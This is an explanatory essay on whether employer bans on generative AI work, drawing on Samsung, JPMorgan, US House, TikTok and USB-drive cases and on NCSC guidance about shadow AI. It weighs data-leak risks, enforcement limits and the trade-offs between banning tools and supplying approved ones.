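# Can Employers Ban Generative AI? Evidence from Workplaces and from Earlier Limits on Email and SaaS

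## What counts as a ban, and how employers have used them

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released to the public in late November 2022. Its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January (CNN, 2023). Some of them were using it for work, on accounts their employers had neither bought nor tested, and in the first half of 2023 several large companies told staff to stop.

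A ban is an employer's rule that staff may not use generative AI, or a named tool, for work. It counts as a ban even if no technical measure enforces it or it covers ChatGPT but not Gemini.

### Unapproved is not the same as forbidden

Staff were adopting software on their own long before ChatGPT. Software as a service (SaaS), which the supplier runs and customers use over the internet, made this easy because a worker with a browser could start using it without the IT department. Shadow IT means hardware, software and online services that people use for work without their employer's approval, and shadow AI is the part of it that consists of AI tools. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the term "shadow AI" similarly in a September 2026 post, applying it to AI that falls outside an organisation's approved systems and processes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's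 *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

That definition covers two different kinds of worker. One works for a firm with no AI policy and asks Gemini to tidy up a spreadsheet, which nobody has approved or forbidden. The other has read a memo banning chatbots but uses one anyway and keeps quiet about it. Only the second is engaged in hidden use, meaning use that a worker knows the employer forbids and does not disclose.

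The NCSC cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools that their employer had not approved, a practice known as shadow AI. This is not the share of workers who break bans, because many of those employees may have worked for employers that had not banned AI.

### Where the text goes

Much of the worry about these tools concerns what happens to the text staff type in, which depends heavily on the kind of account. A consumer account is a free or personal subscription under the supplier's terms for individuals. An enterprise account is one the employer buys under a contract with its own terms for data, retention and administration.

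When a worker pastes a draft contract into a personal ChatGPT account, the text goes to servers belonging to OpenAI and its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI may train its models on conversations by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The worker can opt out, but only for new conversations. Even after an opt-out, giving a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may make the whole conversation available for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If the worker deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the text from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A "temporary chat" isn't used for training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

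In the meantime, a limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors may open the contract to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs this access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed or used. The employer normally can't read the contract there, because the worker manages the personal account.

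Other suppliers have their own terms, which change over time. On consumer plans for Claude, Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. The July 2026 changes to its privacy policy covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Team and Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

If the worker pastes the same contract into an enterprise account instead, the text still goes to the supplier. But according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, OpenAI encrypts the text in storage and in transit and does not train on it unless the organisation opts in. OpenAI also warns users in *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* that administrators at the employer may be able to view, export, retain or delete prompts, uploaded files and replies, along with records of sign-ins and activity. An enterprise account therefore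 gives the employer control over the supplier and reduces the worker's privacy from the employer. The two accounts stay separate even when one person signs in to both, so a worker with an enterprise account can still put company text into the personal one by mistake.

The risk people mention most is that a model will learn a secret during training and repeat it to a stranger. Stored data can also leak. CIO Dive reported that in March 2023 a software bug unrelated to training let a small percentage of ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of 1.2% of active Plus subscribers.

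### The forms a ban takes

The simplest ban is a sentence in the acceptable use policy, the employer's written rules on what staff may do with its computers, networks and accounts. A written rule can apply anywhere, including to a worker's own phone at home, but it does not block any tools. It depends on staff reading it, understanding which tools it covers and deciding to comply.

A network block enforces a ban through equipment on the company's network, which checks each request against a list of addresses and refuses those on the list. It covers every device connected to that network, whoever owns it, but not devices connected another way, such as a personal phone on a mobile data plan. Somebody also has to keep the list current as new services appear. Blocking by address works poorly when the employer wants to allow enterprise accounts but refuse consumer accounts on the same website,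 or when a chatbot is built into office software that staff need for other work.

Employers can also place restrictions on company devices rather than on the network. Management software on a laptop or phone lets the IT department decide which programs run and which sites open, and the settings still apply when the device leaves the office. They do not cover a personal phone or home computer unless its owner has agreed to let the employer manage it.

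Data loss prevention software scans content leaving an organisation for sensitive information, then issues a warning, blocks the transfer or records it. It might search pasted text or an uploaded file for card numbers, a "confidential" label or a match with a known document. An employer can therefore allow access to a chatbot and stop only certain information from reaching it. The software is good at detecting information in a recognisable form, but much worse at detecting, say, a takeover plan described in ordinary words. It also runs only where the employer has installed it.

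Employers back all of these with discipline. The threat of dismissal covers everything the written rule covers, including use on personal phones, but an employer can carry it out only against use it discovers.

### Samsung, 2023 to 2026

Employers deciding whether to ban generative AI in early 2023 had fewer options than they have now. OpenAI used what people typed into the ChatGPT website to train its model. It exempted text sent through its API, but the API was for programmers building OpenAI's models into their companies' software, and did not suit an office worker who just wanted to ask a question. OpenAI announced a training opt-out for ChatGPT users only in late April 2023, when it also said that business subscribers would be opted out automatically.

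Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of chips and phones, is probably the best-known case from that spring. Samsung banned ChatGPT after engineers leaked code, but it had also restricted the tool before the leak. It had been keeping ChatGPT out of its workplaces for fear of leaks, according to *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), the Korean magazine report that broke the story. On 11 March 2023 it lifted the restriction in its Device Solutions division, which makes chips, with a notice asking staff to be careful and to enter no private information. The Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and home appliances, kept its prohibition.

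The chip division had three incidents within 20 days. One employee hit an error in a program that downloads equipment measurement data, copied all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed the recording with a separate app and had ChatGPT write the minutes.

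All three employees were using a tool that their division had just allowed, as Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident* also notes. The leaks are therefore not evidence of hidden use or of a ban failing. If anything, they support restriction, because a general warning did little once the consumer site was open. But there were only three incidents, among an unknown number of people using the tool without trouble, and none of the reports describes an outsider obtaining the code. Samsung stressed to its staff that the company could not retrieve text once it had reached an outside server.

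Samsung's first response was fairly mild. It capped each prompt at 1,024 bytes (roughly 170 words of English), began investigating the employees, and warned that it might block ChatGPT on the company network if the same thing happened again. A cap of that size stops someone from pasting in a whole program, but not a yield figure or a password.

The memo that made international news followed on 28 April, according to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023), though a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023) says Samsung notified staff on Monday 1 May. The memo, sent to the DX division, barred staff there from using ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. IBTimes UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns* describes the scope slightly differently, as company-owned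 devices and internal networks. Outside work, employees could still use the tools but could not enter company information or personal information connected with their jobs. No technical measure could enforce that rule outside work.

*Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Samsung warned staff that violating its security policies could lead to discipline "up to and including termination of employment". Samsung also said the restriction was temporary, until it had a secure way to use the technology, and promised its own tools for translating and summarising documents. The chip division, where the three reported leaks had taken place, heavily curtailed use but did not ban it outright, so the strictest rule applied to the division that had never allowed the tools. In an internal survey that April, 65% of respondents said the tools posed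 a security risk, though this does not show that they wanted a ban.

Samsung's "temporary" restrictions on outside AI services lasted a little over three years, during which it steered employees towards Gauss, its in-house AI. In April and May 2026 it tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees and began writing operating policies for different roles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. Digital Today reported that access would be limited to certain employees. All three services opened to the DX division on 12 June, and Gauss stayed because it connects to the company's internal systems (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). The chip division had no date yet. Nine days after the DX launch, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings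 ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced enterprise access to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX employees worldwide.

Samsung said it made the change to improve productivity, speed up decisions and offer a choice of tools. Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* reports that the company was still building a security framework to manage the risk. The reversal is good evidence that Samsung came to believe the ban's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. But Samsung did not say whether employees had been obeying the ban, so the reversal is poor evidence of how many people broke it.

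### JPMorgan, 2023 to 2026

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had restricted ChatGPT among its staff worldwide earlier, in February 2023. A person familiar with the decision told CNN that the measure was temporary and that no particular incident had prompted it. According to this person, the bank already limited third-party software for compliance reasons, and ChatGPT fell under those limits. On this account, the ban had little to do with AI specifically, because the bank would have restricted any outside program that had not gone through its checks.

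Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorgan's chief data and analytics officer, later gave a reason closer to Samsung's. She said the bank had not wanted to expose its data to outside providers or let them train models on it, according to NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant*. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different tests of success. A compliance rule works if the bank can show that unvetted software stayed out of its business, while a data-protection rule works if the data stays inside the bank.

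By then the bank had built a replacement called LLM Suite, an internal portal that gives employees access to large language models from outside suppliers. It launched with a model from OpenAI, but JPMorgan can swap models without changing the portal. The dates in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* suggest that work began around the middle of 2023, a few months after the restriction. The bank released the portal in stages. Fortune (2024) reported that it had reached roughly 50,000 people in July 2024, about eighteen months after the restriction, and that an email to the asset and wealth management division described it as the firm's "ChatGPT-like product". In August the figure was above 60,000, out of some 313,000 employees, and by mid-May 2025 it was 200,000.

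JPMorgan gave nearly everyone access through its own portal, without deciding that consumer ChatGPT was safe. It bars suppliers from training on its data, including employees' prompts, and vets each model before adding it to the portal. Because the bank runs the portal itself, it pays for computing rather than a licence per person, so an unused account costs almost nothing. That made the wide rollout easier to justify. In the April 2026 *Letter to Shareholders*, the bank's chief operating officer, Piepszak (2026), still described LLM Suite as a tool that gives employees time back, and said the bank had added an AI agent to help staff with tasks across the firm.

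Few employers could copy JPMorgan's approach. The bank expects to spend about $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, yet most of its staff waited well over a year for an approved tool.

### How common bans were, and a recent one

Several companies besides Samsung and JPMorgan also limited how staff used generative AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple restricted some workers' use of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in May 2023, and that Amazon had warned staff in January against uploading confidential information. Bank of America and Citigroup banned or restricted the tools. In Korea, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the steelmaker POSCO barred chatbots at work. These measures differed considerably, and Amazon's was a warning rather than a ban.

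The usual estimate of how widely organisations banned generative AI comes from the network equipment company Cisco, whose *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (January 2024) reported that 27% had done so "at least temporarily". That share can include bans that had already ended, and it covers only the period up to the start of 2024. The respondents were 2,600 privacy and security professionals around the world, and 63% reported controls to limit exposure, according to Constellation Research's *Privacy, data concerns abound in enterprise, says Cisco study* (2024). People in these jobs tend to work for organisations large enough to employ them. The share is much lower when workers are asked, with about 6% in Denmark reporting a prohibition.

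Employers still ban generative AI, but some bans now name specific products instead of the whole technology, as do certain governments' rules. The Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's national organisation, bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). A DNC official explained that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools, and said that staff use of AI had risen this year under the policy. The official gave no numbers, and a rise in overall AI use doesn't show whether any staff still use ChatGPT. The DNC evidently wanted its staff to use one AI product rather than avoid AI altogether.

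### What it would mean for a ban to work

An employer might want a ban to stop use altogether. Few workplace rules of any kind would meet that standard, and a ban would fail it if even one worker used generative AI on a personal phone.

A more modest aim is to reduce use. Whether a ban achieves this depends on how many of the same staff would have used ChatGPT without it, so continued use by some of them doesn't show whether the ban worked. If half would have used ChatGPT without the ban and a tenth use it now, the ban has had a large effect.

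Reducing harm is a separate aim from reducing use, because harm depends on what people type and into which account. Samsung could have tolerated a good deal of chatbot use if no source code had gone into it. A ban might also reduce total use and still leave the employer worse off, if the remaining use moves to consumer accounts where nobody at the company can see it.

Finally, an employer may need a ban to meet a legal duty, such as keeping client information confidential or keeping unvetted software out of regulated work. Such a ban succeeds if the employer does what the law or the regulator requires. Sometimes a written rule and reasonable enforcement are enough, but if the duty is to achieve a result, a rule that staff ignore is no defence. People who say that bans do or don't work may have any of these four aims in mind, and evidence about one can be nearly useless for judging another.

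## The case against bans

Most opponents of bans judge them by the harm that results. They expect some staff to use generative AI whatever the rules are, and they think an employer is better off knowing about it. The most authoritative body to take roughly this view is the NCSC, which advises British organisations on cyber security and, unlike most other opponents of bans, has no product to sell them.

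### What the NCSC expects and advises

The NCSC expects unapproved use to continue, according to "The hidden risks of shadow AI", the 7 September 2026 post in which it cited the 71% figure. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, it wrote that where cybersecurity policies "cannot meet business needs", staff are likely to keep adopting new AI services before their employer has had time to assess them and provide alternatives. It thinks cheaper and more widely available AI will reinforce the trend.

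On this account, people go around the rules mainly because their employer doesn't supply what their work needs. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* also lists unclear or overly restrictive policies as a cause, and concludes that simply banning AI tools is unlikely to be effective. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

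The NCSC therefore advises employers to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it. It recommends finding out why staff use unapproved tools, offering secure alternatives, setting clear limits, and making it safe for people to talk about what they use. It asks workers to think about which service they are using before they share data, rather than to stop using AI, even if it feels natural to stick with the service they use at home.

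Part of this reasoning predates the post. The NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance of July 2023 told employers to avoid "unnecessary lockdowns", to give staff a quick way to request new services, and not to blame people who resorted to workarounds because their tools were inadequate. If an employer punishes one worker, the others will keep quiet about their own workarounds, and the employer will know even less about what staff are using.

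How far the NCSC opposes bans is open to interpretation. ITPro's headline about an NCSC post describes it as "calling for a crackdown on shadow AI". Heaton (2026), in *Your policy is why they went around you*, interprets the same post as saying that a firmer ban treats only the symptom. Heaton, whose consultancy Steelwise sells advice on this problem, adds that a stricter rule mostly reduces the employer's visibility. The NCSC clearly wants less unapproved use and doubts that bans alone will achieve it. But an employer could follow its advice and still forbid ChatGPT, provided it offered staff an alternative about as good.

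### Governments as employers

Some governments have given their own departments similar advice. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2023) that discouraged US agencies from "imposing broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. Agencies were to restrict specific services after assessing their risks, and to give staff secure access at least for experiments and low-risk routine tasks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a follow-up order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. But that April, the White House promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) to end "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" on agencies' use of American AI.

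In October 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency issued guidance encouraging agencies to let staff use public generative AI tools. It argues in *Managing access to public generative AI tools* that "restrictive policies drive significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight." The OECD reports only that many Australian agencies had been cautious about access and that "in some cases" staff had used the tools on personal devices or outside approved systems. This shows that restriction did not end use, but not that it increased it.

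### DNV's argument that refusal is the larger risk

DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company that also sells cyber security services, says in *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) that refusing AI is often the most dangerous position a head of security can take, even though it feels the safest.

DNV argues that a security team that refuses to approve an AI tool "trades a managed risk for an unmanaged one". Its example is an employee with a tight deadline who knows that a free chatbot would help, but whose employer has blocked AI tools and supplied none of its own. DNV says many people in that position will put the deadline ahead of the policy, and a screenshot uploaded from a personal device is enough to leak confidential information. The employer has no record of the upload and can't enforce its deletion. If the information later turns up somewhere it shouldn't, investigators have nothing to examine,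 because the traffic never crossed the company's network. If the screenshot showed a patient's notes, the employee may also have broken privacy law without realising it.

DNV recommends that employers buy an enterprise licence, make the approved service easier to reach than the free ones, and tell staff what kinds of information they may put into each tool. Its argument is therefore against bans that give staff no alternative. It is a weak objection to the Democratic National Committee's rule, which forbids two chatbots but provides a third.

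DNV's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. DNV cites an MIT study in which workers at over 90% of companies used personal AI tools while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription, and infers that bans have led workers to hide their use. But a company without a subscription may not have banned AI, so these figures can't separate the effect of a ban from that of having no policy. DNV also cites Samsung's leaks, which did not happen under a ban.

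### The argument step by step

Opponents rarely set their argument out in full. In its strongest form it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Workers gain from generative AI. (Empirical.)
2. Access is cheap or free, and part of it lies outside the employer's reach. (Empirical.)
3. Employers detect forbidden use poorly. (Empirical.)
4. So some staff go on using the tools under a ban. (A prediction, which surveys can check directly.)
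5. An employer cannot guide, contract for or investigate use that staff conceal. (Close to true by definition.)
6. So a ban leaves the employer worse off than supervised permission would. (An empirical comparison, and the weakest step.)

Workers probably do gain from using AI, since people would not risk discipline for a tool they found useless. The size of the gain is less certain. Microsoft, which sells AI for office work, estimated that UK employees save around 12 billion hours a year with AI. That is about seven hours a week for each of the roughly 34 million people in work in the UK, including those who never use a chatbot. This looks too high, but the argument depends only on workers believing that the tools help them.

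The argument that employees can get around bans rests mostly on their phones. In Communications of the ACM's *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, Doug Ross of the consultancy Capgemini describes a software developer who has no approved tool and uses a phone to get an answer from an unapproved site. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, points out that AI models on employees' phones can read a work screen through the camera without connecting to the employer's systems. He calls bans "security theatre" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Shadow AI Is the Next Big Governance Challenge for CISOs*. Google sells Gemini and so gains when companies drop their bans, but Chuvakin's point about phones is right regardless.

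Chuvakin also argues that AI is harder to detect than earlier unapproved software, which left programs on devices and unusual traffic on the network. A chatbot session in a browser looks like ordinary browsing, and a session on a personal phone may leave no trace on any company system. This argument is much more convincing for phones than for company laptops. In *Sunlight AI*, Lee argues against bans on behalf of SANS, a security training company. Yet he tells employers to begin by searching their network logs for ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which would be pointless if most use were invisible.

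A manager at Nexthink runs into the same difficulty in TechRadar's *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (2026). He argues that blocking a tool on a laptop moves its use to a phone or a personal email address, where the security team can't see it. He recommends the kind of monitoring that Nexthink sells, which automatically detects unapproved AI from network traffic and device activity. An employer could run that monitoring alongside a ban if it works, but it won't detect use that has moved to personal phones.

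The risks of concealed use are less open to dispute. An employee who hides a chatbot from the employer can't ask a colleague which documents are safe to paste into it. The text goes to the supplier under consumer terms, and the employer has no log to check after a leak.

### From continued use to a worse outcome

Even if all of that is true, a ban leaves the employer worse off only if any extra harm each remaining user does outweighs the drop in users.

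Suppose that in a firm of 1,000 people, 500 would use an approved tool if it were allowed, and 100 would secretly use chatbots under a ban. The ban then causes more harm only if a secret user is likely to do more than five times as much damage as an open one. If 50 of the 500 would also secretly use a personal account, a secret user has to be more than ten times as harmful. These numbers are invented, but anyone who claims that bans backfire implicitly assumes some numbers of this kind, and the opponents of bans quoted here do not supply them.

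It is realistic to assume that some secret use continues when employers permit AI. The Nexthink manager himself reports that only 22% of workers rely exclusively on the AI tools their employer provides. He treats nearly all the rest as users of unapproved tools, although some of them may use no AI at all. Workers also have reasons for secrecy besides bans, and an approved tool doesn't remove them. According to *Manage unapproved AI use*, the Australian government's advice to businesses, people may see AI as cheating, or may not want colleagues to think them lazy or less capable.

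A secret user could be five or ten times as harmful as a permitted one. Consumer terms are worse for the employer than enterprise terms, and a ban may deter careful staff but not careless ones, leaving an unusually risky group of users. On the other hand, copying a long document onto a phone is tedious, and somebody who fears discovery may ask only short questions. Permission can also bring risks that secret phone use doesn't. The NCSC warns that an attacker who exploits a vulnerable AI agent, software that acts on a user's behalf, could gain all the data, services and privileges the agent has. The warning appears in a post about unapproved tools, but it applies equally to an approved agent with access to company files.

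Chuvakin's version of the claim is "If you ban AI, you will have more shadow AI". This is partly true by definition. When an employer bans a tool it used to approve, all remaining use of that tool becomes shadow AI, even if nine in ten users have stopped. The employer is worse off only if the remaining use does more harm than everything the ban prevented.

Lee writes that managed experimentation "doesn't mean zero incidents", but that it lets an employer see incidents sooner, contain them faster and explain them to a regulator with logs. An employer that has to account for each leak might reasonably prefer several recorded leaks to one it can't reconstruct. An employer with secrets that must not leak even once would probably choose differently.

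### What a ban gives up

Another argument against bans applies even when everyone obeys them. If generative AI makes staff more productive, an employer whose ban works perfectly loses all of that gain. This argument is in tension with the one about hidden use, because the more closely staff obey, the more productivity the employer loses and the less secret use it has to worry about. A ban can cause both problems at once, but a critic can't count both in full.

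Employers that ban generative AI lose some output, among other things. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, told Infosecurity Magazine that no company wants to risk becoming uncompetitive.

Another argument against bans is that they deprive employees of practice. In *Not sensitive?*, a commentary on the Australian guidance, the law firm Mallesons observes that restricting access left government staff without practical experience of an increasingly common technology. Lee predicts that companies with bans will compete against rivals whose employees have had two years to build their skills. He compares employees under a ban to small children who play football badly because their parents kept them off the playground. The analogy isn't evidence, but one insurer he met had needed nine weeks of workshops to get about 60% of roughly 60 human resources staff using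 AI, so adoption may take longer than granting access.

It is unclear how much employers lose by starting late. Chatbots have changed a great deal since 2023, and some tricks that early users learned are probably of little use now. An employer that bans generative AI for six months while it negotiates an enterprise contract gives up much less than Samsung did with its three-year ban.

### When everyone breaks the rule

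A ban that many people ignore may also weaken the employer's other rules. Staff who see colleagues using ChatGPT without being punished may conclude that the whole acceptable use policy is optional, including the parts about passwords and customer records. This is likely to be worse when senior staff break the ban. At a conference roundtable that Lee ran for 40 leaders from banks, government and industry, somebody asked how to handle shadow AI when executives were already using banned tools, and the group discussed little else for the next two hours.

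If an employer punishes staff for breaking the ban, they may stay silent about what they do, as the NCSC warns, but if it ignores violations, everyone can see that the ban isn't enforced. Opponents of bans prefer to relax the rule to one staff will follow because this avoids both problems.

The NCSC's principles on security culture, set out in *The cyber security culture iceberg diagram*, are the closest official support for the claim that breaking one rule makes people more likely to break another, but they don't make that claim. The NCSC treats social norms as an influence on how securely people behave, asks leaders to model secure behaviour, and calls for rules that are easy to understand and have some flexibility. Where a norm conflicts with security, it recommends either designing the security better or tackling the norm directly, and the second option could include enforcing a ban properly.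 Lee's anecdote can't establish the claim either, since an executive who ignores the AI policy may have been ignoring the password policy for years.

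## The case for bans

Supporters of bans can agree with opponents that some staff will secretly keep using ChatGPT on their phones and still think the employer is better off with a ban. Employers that ban generative AI tend to explain the decision in a short memo, so much of the case for bans has to come from what these employers did and how it turned out.

### A rule that most people obey

A ban can be useful even if some employees ignore it. In the earlier example of a firm of 1,000 people, a ban cuts the number of chatbot users from 500 to 100. If the remaining users behave as they did before, the firm has a fifth as many people who might paste in something they shouldn't.

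How much a ban protects an employer depends on the kind of harm. When customer records leak a few at a time, the damage is roughly proportional to the number of leaks, so cutting the number of users to a fifth cuts the damage to about a fifth. With a trade secret, a single leak may do all the damage. If each of n users independently has a chance p of pasting in the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, a ban that reduces the number of users from 500 to 100 cuts that chance from 39% to 10%. If p is 1 in 100, the chance falls only from 99% to 63%, so somebody will probably still paste in the secret. An employer with careless staff would protect a trade secret better by keeping it from most of them.

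The real example most favourable to bans comes from Australia. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services. Only one operator reported no shadow AI, and it credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. Managers at the others said shadow AI was common, and one estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people used it.

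One operator out of 27 is weak evidence, and managers could report only what they could see. A company that blocks every chatbot on its network will see no use there, even if staff use chatbots on their phones. Several of the other managers thought blocking would push use onto personal devices, but they couldn't see those devices either.

Government workers, who probably face tighter rules than most, report somewhat less unapproved AI use. Butler (2026) reports in *Shadow AI in government* that about 27% of government professionals use unapproved tools, compared with 34% of professionals across industries. Differences in the work itself could explain this modest gap. Butler argues against prohibition but recommends allow-lists, as long as staff also get approved tools that meet their needs. An allow-list lets only listed programs run, so in effect it bans any chatbot that isn't on it.

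### Duties that leave no choice

For some employers, a law or contract determines whether they can use a tool, regardless of how its benefits compare with its risks. Australian operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents and maintain a risk-management programme that covers information security and suppliers. An unassessed chatbot is outside that programme. Even if it does no harm, the operator may be unable to show a regulator what data went into it or how it influenced a decision. Banks have a comparable duty to keep records, and US regulators have fined them over staff messages on unapproved apps.

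Contracts can have the same effect. In 2026 the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work, and a contractor that preferred Claude could not get around this by having a secure enterprise account and a sensible policy.

This argument is strong but narrow. It justifies keeping a tool out of regulated work only until the employer has assessed it and found it acceptable. It gives a water company little reason to ban Gemini for unregulated tasks such as planning an office party. The employer also has to enforce the ban, since a regulator will care about what staff did as well as what the policy told them.

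### Buying time

A temporary ban gives an employer time to test tools and negotiate terms. Samsung and JPMorgan both described their restrictions this way. The US House of Representatives is a more useful example because its officials explained what they were doing in the meantime.

In June 2023 the U.S. House banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed limited use of the paid one (Axios, *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot*, 2024). Clocker (2024) testified for the House's administrative office that lawyers and security staff had reviewed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and that the House approved ChatGPT Plus only after securing changes to its terms and conditions. Staff could request other tools through a review process like the one for other cloud services (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024).

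The House then banned Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in March 2024. Its security office thought Copilot might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. Catherine Szpindor, the chief administrative officer, had the commercial version removed and blocked on all House Windows devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). Five days later she told staff that her office would review a more secure version built for governments.

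That review and others took about a year and a half. FedScoop reports that a working group tested ChatGPT with dozens of House offices during the wider process. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would get Copilot after all, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers* reports that the House planned to offer up to 6,000 licences for a year, with "heightened legal and data protection".

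It is unclear how many staffers used Copilot on their own phones while they waited. But by holding off, the House got better terms from OpenAI and a more protected version of Copilot. Refusing access may have helped in the negotiations, since a supplier has less reason to change its terms for a customer whose staff already depend on the product.

The US military imposed a similar ban in November 2008. U.S. Strategic Command ordered the armed forces to stop using thumb drives, memory cards and some other removable media because a worm was spreading through military networks by copying itself from one drive to another, according to Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010). The order left staff with no approved drive. Garamone (2010) writes in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* that they had to find other ways to move data between machines.

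Strategic Command allowed drives again in February 2010, after 15 months, under strict controls. Its deputy commander, Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, said this followed "extensive testing of mitigation measures", as quoted in FCW's *DOD details strict flash drive rules* (2010). The command stressed in *Federal Times clarification USB policy* that it had not repealed the ban and that only drives the government had bought and owned could return. The Army kept its own ban for the time being, even on government-owned drives, according to Army News Service's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* (2010).

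The new drive policy made much the same distinction that employers now make between consumer and enterprise accounts. It is harder to tell whether personnel had obeyed the original ban. Route Fifty called it unpopular and "potentially unenforceable", but that judgement doesn't show how many people violated it.

In both cases the institution replaced its ban with a more permissive policy once it had done its checks. A temporary ban is supposed to work this way, but nothing ensures that the change happens on schedule. Samsung's ban lasted over three years. An employer that wants the benefit of delay without drifting into a permanent ban would be wise to set a date for a decision and pay somebody to prepare for it.

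### Narrow bans on products, data and features

A ban on one product should be easier to enforce than a ban on all generative AI. The IT department has fewer addresses to block, and staff who lose one tool can usually do the job with another.

TikTok should be an easy app to ban, because most civil servants don't need it for work. Congress barred it from federal devices in December 2022, when the Beijing company ByteDance owned it. *“No TikTok on Government Devices” Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023) then gave agencies 30 days to find the app, remove it and block traffic to it. Agencies could make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, but had to document each one and could not exempt a whole agency.

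In June 2023, federal inspectors tested Internal Revenue Service (IRS) devices at three sites. They found that the US tax authority's block on TikTok worked for everyone outside the Criminal Investigation division, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023). IRS managers said they had always blocked TikTok on computers, and the agency had blocked it on 6,300 mobile devices before the law passed.

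The ban had large gaps, though. More than 2,800 mobile devices belonging to criminal investigators could still reach TikTok's website, as could the computers of about 900 investigators. By August 2023 the investigators' division had neither blocked the site nor requested an exception. IRS management later rejected the inspectors' recommendation to block the site on the mobile devices. The inspectors also found 23 devices that communications staff used to monitor social media, which the IRS had left out of its device management software because they never connected to its network. The IRS added them three months after the inspectors raised the problem.

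Most of these gaps involved people who had, or might have had, a work reason to look at TikTok. The inspectors checked whether a device could reach the site, not how many people used it.

Personal phones caused a different problem. About 770 people used their own devices for IRS work, and White House budget officials told the inspectors that the ban applied to those devices. IRS officials replied that they could not dictate or enforce what people did on their own phones without violating constitutional rights. They eventually agreed to resolve the matter with the budget office. This dispute was over a single app, so a private employer that bans every chatbot can expect trouble with workers' phones too.

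Even a ban on one company's products takes upkeep. The Treasury listed 26 sites and apps besides TikTok that agencies should block. The inspectors found that the IRS was blocking 25 of them on computers but only five on mobile devices, until its managers ordered fixes.

The federal ban on TikTok ended after the reason for it no longer applied. In July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) concluded that the law no longer covered TikTok's American version, because a mostly American-owned venture now ran it independently of ByteDance and had changed its algorithm and security. The White House lifted the ban in August with a short memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026). North Dakota also dropped its ban, but staff there must still put TikTok through the state's ordinary application review (State of North Dakota, *Armstrong rescinds TikTok ban*). An employer that states its reason for banning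 a product will more easily know when to end the ban.

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was the only AI tool that all 27 of the Australian operators blocked. They did so on government advice, and 13 of them were public bodies. Many of the operators also supplied approved tools, most commonly Copilot, so blocking DeepSeek took little away from their staff. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure whether anyone used it at home, but a worker who has lost one chatbot out of several has little reason to break the rule.

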